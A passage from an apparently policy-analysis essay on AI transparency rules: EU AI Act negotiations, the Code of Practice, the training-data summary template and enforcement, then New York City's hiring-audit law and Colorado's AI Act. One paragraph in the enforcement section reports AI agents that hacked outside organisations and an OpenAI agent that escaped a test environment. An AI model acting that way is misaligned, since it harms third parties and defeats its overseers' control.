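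Under the enacted law, makers of general-purpose models must give information to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), to companies that build products on the models, and to the public. Most of the negotiation over transparency was about what information each group would receive.

### The Council's plan to extend the high-risk rules

Governments and companies were already arguing about general-purpose models before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links the models' late addition to the Act to the rapid spread of generative AI. The Council's general approach of December 2022 contained a new Article 4b, which would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. These requirements included technical documentation for regulators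 and instructions for users.

The Council extended the requirements in principle but left their content for later. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would assess their impact in detail before they applied, and then specify how they should apply through an implementing act, a more detailed regulation adopted under the main law.

BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection has some merit, because the same model can write poems or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know how it will be used. But if the law put every duty on the companies that buy access to a model, they could not perform some of them, such as documenting training data they have never seen.

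### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT became popular. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led this work, proposed a high-risk label for systems that write complex texts without human oversight, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The centre-right member Axel Voss replied that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. Parliament then chose separate duties for "foundation models", models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

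*Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a draft of 14 April 2023, was stricter than the text Parliament adopted in June. It would have required developers of generative models to "document and disclose" their use of copyrighted training data. The June text required only "a sufficiently detailed summary" of that use, though it made clear that the summary had to be public, which the April draft had not. The April draft also required developers to notify national regulators of serious incidents and to involve independent experts in testing. The June text dropped the duty to report incidents from Article 28b and listed the use of independent experts only as one example of an appropriate method.

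The June text (EUR-Lex) still required a lot of disclosure. Developers had to give companies building on their models "extensive technical documentation" and keep it available to national regulators for ten years. They also had to register every foundation model in the EU's public database, including open-source models. The entry would have covered:

- the sources of the training data
- the model's capabilities and limitations
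- foreseeable risks, with reasons for any that the developer could not mitigate
- computing power and training time
- performance on benchmarks and the results of internal and external tests.

The summary of copyrighted training data was an additional duty for generative models.

### The negotiations of late 2023

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that their opposition led Parliament's negotiators to walk out of a meeting. In a joint paper of November 2023, the three governments favoured codes of conduct under which developers would describe each model's abilities and limits in a "model card" and would face no fines at first.

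On 28 November the Council's Spanish presidency sent the governments a compromise that it said contained "only very limited obligations" (Council of the European Union). Developers could demonstrate compliance by following codes of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted, but the codes would supplement binding duties in the law rather than replace them. In a footnote, the presidency also planned a recital on model cards.

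This draft no longer required developers to register their models in the public database. It split the information among a technical file, a shorter set of documents for companies building on the model, and a public summary of training content. Most of this structure became Article 53, but the negotiators who reached a deal in December, or the officials who finished the text afterwards, changed several details.

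The presidency's draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Article 55 of the enacted law, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires this only for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. But the enacted law sets a lower computing threshold for this group, which brings in more models. The draft presumed that a model had the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 calculations, while the enacted Article 51 sets the figure at 10^25, a tenth as many.

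### Who receives each disclosure

Regulators receive a model's technical documentation only on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Developers must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. If their model has systemic risk, they must also report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55.

| Information | Recipient in Parliament's text, 2023 | Recipient in the enacted law, 2024 |
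|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | The public, for copyrighted data in generative models | The public, for all content in all general-purpose models |
| Computing power and training time | The public | AI Office, on request |
| Capabilities and limitations | The public | Companies building on the model |
| Test results | The public | AI Office, on request |
| Risks the developer could not mitigate | The public, with reasons | No separate disclosure |
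| Energy use | No named recipient | AI Office, on request |
| Serious incidents | None under Article 28b | AI Office, for models with systemic risk |

The public lost the most when the negotiators dropped registration. Under Parliament's text, a journalist could have used a public database to compare the computing power, test results and unresolved risks of competing models. The enacted law does not require developers to publish any of these. The AI Office can obtain more detail on request than the database would have contained, such as the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

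The enacted law also requires developers to give the AI Office less information about models without systemic risk. In the presidency's draft, every developer had to describe its evaluation methods and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The enacted list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, requires these details only for models with systemic risk. Article 53 still mentions evaluation results for all models, so the AI Office can ask for the results but has a weaker claim to a full account of the methods. The enacted annex added one item, the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

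Companies that build on a model get less information about its data under the enacted law than the presidency's draft would have given them. The draft included a datasheet with the number of data points and an account of how the developer had obtained and selected them. The enacted list, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, covers only the type and origin of the data and the methods of curation. This matters, for example, to a maker of hiring software checking whether older workers are poorly represented in the data. The enacted list does add the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), which the draft had included only in the technical file.

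These companies can also complain to the European Commission if a developer breaks Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's page *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. Article 89 gives this right to them but not to copyright holders, for whom the public summary is largely meant.

Developers of open-source models do not have to provide documentation to the AI Office or to other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use. They must still publish the summary of training data, which makes sense because people can't tell from a model's parameters what data produced them.

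### From copyrighted works to all content

The public summary of training content is the only disclosure requirement that clearly expanded after Parliament's vote. Parliament's text required it only from developers of generative models and only for copyrighted data. The enacted law requires it for every general-purpose model and for all training content, including personal data and material whose copyright has expired.

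The increase is smaller if the comparison includes Parliament's whole package. The public database would have described the data sources of every foundation model, including sources not protected by copyright. The final summary therefore partly merges two of Parliament's duties. But the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template, while Parliament's database entry required only a "description".

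By 28 November the presidency's draft contained the wider duty in almost its final words. There was a practical reason to widen it, since a summary of all training data is probably easier to write than one limited to copyrighted data. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a text or takes a photograph, and no complete register of protected works exists, so a developer summarising only copyrighted data would have had to work out the legal status of billions of web pages.

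### Recital 107 and the level of detail

Article 53 does not specify how detailed the training-data summary must be. *Recital 107* (ai-act-law.eu) says it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", while taking account of trade secrets. For example, a developer can list the main data collections and describe its other sources in prose. The recital also says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights.

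Suppose a developer trained its model on a copy of much of the web, a licensed newspaper archive, 200,000 books and its users' conversations. A comprehensive summary has to mention all four sources, but it doesn't have to list each book, give each source's share or explain how the developer filtered the web pages. A novelist can check whether her novels are in the book collection if the summary names it and a catalogue is available, but she learns almost nothing useful if the summary refers only to "a range of published books".

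Recital 107's reference to trade secrets goes further than Article 53. The article protects trade secrets in the information that other companies and the authorities receive, but its clause on the public summary has no such exception. The presidency's November draft had no exception there either, and it did not yet include the recital. A court can use the recital, like any other, to interpret "sufficiently detailed", but could hardly use it to excuse a developer from publishing a summary at all.

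Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright compliance and confidentiality finding common ground in generative AI* (2025) describes the recital as giving companies a trade-secret defence for withholding details of their algorithms and data pipelines. Developers probably can withhold those details, because a summary of content can be written without them. But a recital has less legal force than "defence" suggests.

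Under the next recital, the AI Office should monitor whether developers have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it should not check that data work by work for copyright compliance (European Commission's *Recital 108*). Copyright holders therefore have to look for infringements themselves, and the summary may be the only information they have.

### The trade-secret argument

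Developers have a serious argument for keeping training data secret. They often use similar model designs and the same chips, so the choice of data can account for much of the difference in quality. A developer may spend millions on experiments to find out which sources help, how to mix them and what to filter out. Competitors inside or outside the EU could copy the published results for free, and the developer could not make them secret again. A small company whose main advantage is its selection of data may have more to lose than a large one with its own data centres. Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that industry groups consider the trade-secret exemption paramount for protecting innovation.

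In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, Open Future replies that trade secrets do not justify withholding everything. People need to know which datasets a developer used and where they came from before they can exercise their rights. Margoni and King point out that Article 78, which requires authorities to keep information confidential, is subject to the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law for lawful disclosure and the public interest.

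The reply is convincing when applied to the names of sources. A competitor who learns that a model was trained on Wikipedia and a newspaper archive still does not know how much of each was used or how the data was filtered. Secrecy about sources also keeps copyright holders from discovering that a developer used their work, an effect that has little to do with protecting innovation.

But Open Future also wants the public to know how developers filter, anonymise and enrich their data. These steps are much closer to what a competitor would want to copy. The enacted law requires developers to give information about curation to the AI Office and to companies building on the model, while the public gets a general summary. This compromise is defensible if the summary names the data sources, but poor if developers can describe them vaguely.

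### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI began lobbying on general-purpose systems before the disclosure duties in Article 28b existed. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents that TIME magazine obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk. In September, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME published in full.

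OpenAI wrote that its language model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, but accepted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company opposed an amendment that would have made generative systems high-risk if people could mistake their output for authentic human work. It argued that the duties to label AI-generated content and to tell people they were dealing with an AI would be enough. OpenAI was therefore offering these transparency duties as an alternative to the high-risk rules, which would have required more extensive documentation. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions.

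Parliament's June 2023 text neither treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk nor included the amendment OpenAI opposed. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo. OpenAI responded that it had provided the paper at policymakers' request, to explain how it deployed its systems safely and to comment on the draft. It added that the Act had since changed substantially and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

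The documents show what OpenAI requested, but not whether its white paper influenced Parliament's text, which matches several of the requests. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, not to Parliament. Three months after receiving it, the Council approved a plan for applying high-risk requirements to many general-purpose systems. Google and Microsoft had also argued that companies using AI for high-risk purposes should bear the burden, so OpenAI's contribution is hard to isolate. None of the requests that Perrigo reports concerned the disclosure of training data.

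### Requests and outcomes in the trilogues

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, used public records to count lobbying meetings. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to October, when the group collected its data. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Parliament had the most meetings in March, with 67, the same month Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal on generative systems.

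Industry had far more access than its critics, but the timing suggests that companies were reacting to a proposal as well as trying to shape one.

The group's documents are stronger evidence than its counts. It made requests to the Swedish government and obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states during the trilogues. Meta's was 134 pages long and copied the layout of the negotiators' four-column document, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the law.

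| Request | Made by | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused; the duty covers all content |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted; Article 55 does not mention them |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
| Focus on energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | Partly granted; developers document energy use only |
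| Limit AI notices to deepfakes, or to images, audio and video | Google, Microsoft | Refused; notices also cover chatbots and some text |

Microsoft called the duty to disclose training data "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta argued that the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. The duty grew despite these objections. It would probably have disappeared if the largest technology companies had controlled the result. It may have grown because business was divided, since publishers and record companies own valuable copyrights and had good reason to want disclosure.

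Microsoft's success on independent experts is harder to interpret because its request was not the only possible cause. *Byte by byte* cites a Politico report that the US government had also suggested weakening this requirement, by asking only for "sufficiently" independent experts. Parliament had already made their involvement optional by June. The record does not show what persuaded the negotiators.

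On 13 October 2023, Microsoft sent governments an updated paper arguing that the Act should focus on only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed trilogues. This is likely, although the company could also have anticipated an idea already under discussion. If the group is right, one of the companies with most at stake had information about the talks that the public did not.

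### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and national industrial policy

The French and German governments had reason to resist Parliament's rules because each hoped that a domestic company would compete with American developers. The French start-up Mistral AI raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding in May 2023. In Germany, Aleph Alpha raised $500 million to develop language models. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

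The clearest link between a company and its government is Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral. He wrote that Parliament's provisions would effectively prohibit European language models, and he helped initiate an open letter from 150 companies warning of disproportionate compliance costs. His public statements and his role at Mistral are documented, but no documentation shows whether he changed the French position or expressed a view the government already held.

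Corporate Europe Observatory presents the European campaign as support for Big Tech's positions because these start-ups had ties to American technology companies. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of its investors. But these ties do not make the companies' interests identical, and a start-up with eighteen employees could sincerely object to rules that a company of Google's size could easily follow.

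The final law is more consistent with the influence of national industrial policy than with control by the American companies. The Future Society, a policy group cited in *Byte by byte*, estimated that the proposed top tier would include about ten developers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Duties to evaluate models and report incidents were therefore likely to fall mainly on American companies. The open-source exemption helps smaller developers that publish their models, as Mistral did. Neither feature proves that industrial policy was the motive, because legislators concerned only with proportionate regulation could have chosen both.

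Industrial policy also does not explain why Mistral, like every other developer, must publish a summary of its training data. The French government had competing interests. CSPLA (2024), a report from the culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, treated the summary as a way to improve transparency and aimed to propose a template that France could support at European level. The report shows that one ministry saw value in a duty that some French technology companies had reason to oppose, though it came a year after the December 2023 deal and so is not evidence of what French negotiators wanted at the time.

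## The EU code of practice and training-data template, 2024 to 2025

Two documents from July 2025 determine most of what developers of general-purpose models must write to meet their disclosure duties under the AI Act. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The other is the Commission's template for the public summary of training data. Parliament did not vote on either document, although the Commission discussed a draft of the template with a working group of members of Parliament.

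### What signing the Code does

Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that spell out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission can then approve it through an implementing act, as Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

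Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) expected a signature to count in a company's favour. But the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that adherence would not be "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

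In practice the Code may also bind companies that haven't signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the AI Office's letters that it expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so he has seen how it deals with them. If he is right, the AI Office judges all of them by a formally optional document, though a court could still decide that Article 53 requires more or less than the Code does.

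### Three drafts and the final Code

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the December draft added obligations for developers.

The March draft removed the key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office measurable targets for checking whether signatories had kept their commitments. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told stakeholders not to expect the indicators back. The draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The final Code has 12, though some commitments may have been merged rather than cut.

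The March draft also introduced a single form for documenting a model. Companies would give the relevant parts to businesses that build on the model, and to the AI Office "upon request". Article 53 also names national authorities as recipients, but under the draft they would get the documentation only through the AI Office, and only when "strictly necessary" for their supervisory work. The drafters had some legal basis for this, because other articles of the Act route such requests through the AI Office, but the draft gave national authorities narrower access than Article 53 suggests.

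The safety chapter of the final Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a framework describing how they assess and limit systemic risks, and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries. A company can therefore argue that no summary is necessary because the AI Office already has the full text. This commitment is weak, but it goes beyond the Act, which does not require publication of either document.

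The Code is stronger than the Act on outside testing. The Act's negotiators had left out independent experts, but the final Code brought them back. Qualified external evaluators must test signatories' models with systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory looked early enough and found nobody suitable. The second exception depends on how hard the signatory looks, but a signatory that uses no outside evaluators must explain why.

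The Code also made the deadline for reporting incidents more precise. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives them between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Access to the drafters

In the March draft, the chairs described an open process that had drawn 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office had selected the chairs partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. Anyone could read each draft while there was still time to object, but the public could not do this with the emerging compromise in the AI Act trilogues.

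However, the chairs also held workshops for model providers. Developers know best what they can measure and record, so the workshops had a practical purpose, but they also gave the companies the Code would regulate an extra chance to argue for changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that civil society had no comparable access.

In March 2025, some members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the third draft wrongly made it voluntary to assess certain risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. This affects disclosure too, since a company has nothing to report about a risk it never examined. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, also criticised the draft, concluding in its commentary *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that "copyright transparency is unwanted,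 and it shows".

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the one on transparency (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the largest companies did not get everything they wanted from the workshops.

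### The training-data template

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data using the Commission's template, whether or not it signs the Code. The AI Office presented an outline of the template in January 2025 and received written comments from 111 stakeholders. In March, *AI developers, right holders see feedback on EU template* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that discussions would continue "at the political level". Blankvoort and colleagues found this last stage hard to follow because outsiders could not see why the Commission included some fields and left out others.

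Developers and rightsholders wanted very different templates. The trade association CCIA (2025), whose members include leading AI developers, published its own version. It would have had companies disclose the types of data they used and their main sources, provided that this did not compromise trade secrets. For example, a company could have stated that it had scraped public websites. Rightsholders wanted to identify where developers had used their works, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued in *EU Training Data Transparency* that trade secrets deserved "due consideration" but not "absolute deference".

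The Commission compromised between these positions. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name websites they scraped, which CCIA had not offered, but does not require them to list individual works. Developers must name only the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, and small companies only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from any other domain, but developers may decline.

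CCIA's template went further than the Commission's on one point, because it would have had companies explain how they selected their data. The Commission treated that information as commercially sensitive and left it out.

The final template is slightly weaker than the January outline that Slaughter and May describe. The outline required a list of the top 10% of domains for each type of data, such as text or images, while the final version requires a single list that is "representative" of all types. The outline also required developers to give the collection period of every major public dataset, but they now need to do so only if they cannot provide a link. The outline covered steps to remove works after collection if their owners had opted out of AI training, while the final template covers only measures "before and during data collection".

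### What a novelist could learn

The developer in the earlier example trained its model on much of the web, a licensed newspaper archive, 200,000 books and its users' conversations. The table shows what its summary has to contain if it fills in every required field.

| Training data | Required in the summary | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from a public dataset, such as Common Crawl | Name of the dataset and a link | The websites in it |
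| Web pages from the developer's own crawler | Crawler's name, dates, top 10% of domains | Other domains, individual pages |
| Licensed newspaper archive | That it licensed data, and that the data was text | The newspaper's name |
| 200,000 books from a free online collection | A general description | The collection's name |
| Users' conversations | That it used them, and the type of data | The amount |

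A developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of public text, including a dataset of 200,000 books. At about 130,000 tokens per book, the dataset contains 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the total. The developer can therefore list it as "a collection of published books", and a novelist cannot look up whether her titles are in it. The voluntary request procedure would not help her either, because it covers websites and not book collections.

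Some threshold is reasonable, since some developers combine hundreds of small datasets and listing them all would help few readers. But size is a poor measure of a dataset's importance to rightsholders. Recital 107 gives "the main data collections" as an example of what to list, and the Commission could have defined these partly by content, for instance by requiring developers to name any dataset consisting mostly of books, films or music.

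A real summary can be more informative. Blankvoort and colleagues graded one that the Polish project SpeakLeash published for its model Bielik v3. Readers learn that Bielik is a modified Mistral model, that the added data came partly from Polish and EU legal and administrative texts, and that it included the Silesian and Kashubian Wikipedias. Someone who writes for the Kashubian Wikipedia can conclude that her articles were probably used. For details of the public datasets, readers have to consult separate research papers. The summary doesn't cover the data behind the original Mistral model, because a company that modifies a model describes only the data it added. If the original was on the market before 2 August 2025, its summary is not due until 2 August 2027.

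### Summaries published so far

The duty to publish training-data summaries for new models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had published none. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws".

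Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests two reasons for the delay. Companies could wait for a competitor to publish first while there were no penalties, and they may have been reluctant to admit that they all rely on much the same public data. The first explanation fits what happened next. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. If the second explanation is also right, it weakens the trade-secret argument, because naming sources that every competitor already uses reveals little.

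The Lab's most serious finding was that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this of every developer that scrapes the web. Many named Common Crawl but not which of its periodic versions they had used, so nobody could check which pages were included. Mistral left out its crawler's identifier, which website owners need to block the crawler. Google covered whole families of models with one document. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

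The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the Lab had found 80 training-data summaries by early December and counted another 46 models that seemed to need one. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to rightsholders and others.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
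| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The Lab grades optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a company can receive a low grade without having broken the law. A company can also receive a high grade without disclosing much. Bria AI received an A for usefulness for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Still, the good grades of small developers make it hard to argue that the template is too difficult to complete. Larger companies may have more to fear from completing it, such as copyright lawsuits. Signing the Code seems to have made little difference, since Meta, which did not sign, received the same grades as Anthropic, which did.

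*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that lists of data sources do not show how developers turn those sources into a training dataset, or the reasoning behind their choices.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal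 questions.

If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company if it still does not answer. For breaches of the duties themselves, including the duty to publish the summary, fines can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Reports up to early December describe requests for information but no fines.

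In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of that report, states that the AI Office requested more information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. These may be the same requests as those sent in August, since the topics Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen listed match. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a case.

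The companies' answers go to the AI Office, not to the public. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, doubts that even the AI Office will learn enough from them. A company can hand over its test results without explaining why it stopped testing when it did or what it counted as safe, and Lena argues that nothing compels developers to disclose these choices as decisions. The paper proposes a public list of such choices. Companies would have to disclose what they decided on each one but could still decide as they liked.

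## New York City, Colorado, the United Kingdom and China, 2020 to 2026

Negotiators agreed on both the GDPR and the AI Act in trilogues, so the EU's record alone cannot show whether transparency duties would have shrunk under another procedure. Four laws made elsewhere allow a comparison. In New York City, an elected council passes laws and a city agency writes the detailed rules. In Colorado, a bill passed by the legislature normally needs the governor's signature to become law. In the United Kingdom, the unelected House of Lords can amend a bill, but the elected House of Commons usually gets its way. In China, a regulator published draft rules on generative AI and issued the final ones three months later, without a vote in any legislature.

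### New York City: a bill that grew before it shrank

In early 2020, the New York City Council introduced a bill on software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) describes the original text, which put most of the duties on vendors. Under the bill, vendors could sell a hiring tool only if it had been through a bias audit in the past year, and they had to offer the buyer a free audit every year after that. The bill did not require anyone to publish an audit. Employers' only duty was to tell applicants, within 30 days of using a tool, that they had used it and which qualifications or characteristics it assessed.

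Civil rights groups thought this was too weak. At a hearing in November 2020, Daniel Schwarz opposed the bill for the New York Civil Liberties Union. *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2020) pointed out that the bill did not cover tools that employers had built themselves or already owned, and that the notice was unlikely to help a rejected applicant tell whether she had faced discrimination. *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (2020) included a letter from 12 organisations asking for independent auditors, a much wider definition and a right for applicants to sue. They feared that without that right, even the best law would be "little more than a dead letter". In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), the computer scientist supported the bill but wanted more from the notice. She proposed a short standard label, like the one on food packaging,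 that would let applicants understand, correct and contest the information.

The council then strengthened the bill in several ways. It passed the new version in November 2021 by 38 votes to 4, according to the trade association CDIA, and the bill became Local Law 144 without the mayor's signature. The enacted text, *Int. No. 1894-A*, allows an employer to use a hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it in the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. On written request, it must also describe the type and source of the data, unless it already does so on its website.

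The enacted law was narrower than the first bill. The bill required audits to cover every characteristic protected by the city's discrimination law, including age and disability, but the enacted law requires them to cover only race, ethnicity and sex. The council also narrowed the definition of a tool to include only those that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

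### How the city's agency defined "substantially assist"

The council left the qualifier undefined. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, defined it in a rule that went through two drafts. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool falls within the law only if the employer does one of three things:

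- relies on the tool's score, ranking or other output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

If an employer gives 30% of the weight to a software score, 30% to experience and 40% to an interview, the score can easily determine who gets the job, but the law requires no audit or notice. In the earlier example of 300 job applicants, the law may not cover a recruiter who reads every CV alongside its score, for the same reason. If she reads only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, the law applies, because the score alone has eliminated everyone else.

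In ordinary English, a score that makes up 30% of a decision "substantially assists" it. The department therefore excluded many tools that the council's words could have covered, and no council member voted on the change. The department's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), published that December, already contained the narrow reading. The department said it had heard from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, and had modified the definition after the first draft "to ensure greater focus". It did not say who had asked for the change.

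The rule also made the notice easier to miss. The council had required employers to notify "each such employee or candidate", but the rule lets an employer post one general notice on the jobs page of its website. The notice must also "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process", but the rule states that no employer has to provide one. That reading is harsh but defensible, since the council's law mentioned only a request.

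Other parts of the rule increased disclosure. The final version widened the definition of AI, although it kept the narrow reading of "substantially assist", as Proskauer noted. It also specified the numbers that employers must publish, including an impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. In one of the department's examples, 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants move forward, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. The 2020 bill would not have given applicants such figures.

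### Silence from employers

Few employers published the required audit results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers after enforcement began in July 2023. They found 18 audit reports (fewer than 5% of employers) and 13 notices (just over 3%).

The study does not treat these figures as evidence of mass disobedience. An employer that posts nothing may have no hiring software, may have decided that its software's score never outweighs other criteria, or may be breaking the law. Only the employer knows which, because the law does not require it to publish or register its conclusion. The EU's AI Act is stronger on this point, since providers must register the systems they exempt from the high-risk rules.

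A study by Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports found that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17 potential violations at the 32 companies it examined, where the department had found one. The department missed problems that another public body could see from outside, so employers' discretion explains only some of the silence. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 12 organisations had warned in 2020 about relying on an agency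 to enforce the law, but the enacted text did not add the right to sue that they had asked for.

### Colorado: repeal before the first explanation

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The act covered high-risk AI systems used in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A company using such a system would have had to tell people before the decision. If the decision went against someone, the company would have had to give that person the principal reasons, including how and to what extent the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. The EU's Article 86 does not expressly require disclosure of the data's type and source. Developers would also have had to disclose information about their systems to the companies using them and, The Hill reported, to regulators and the public.

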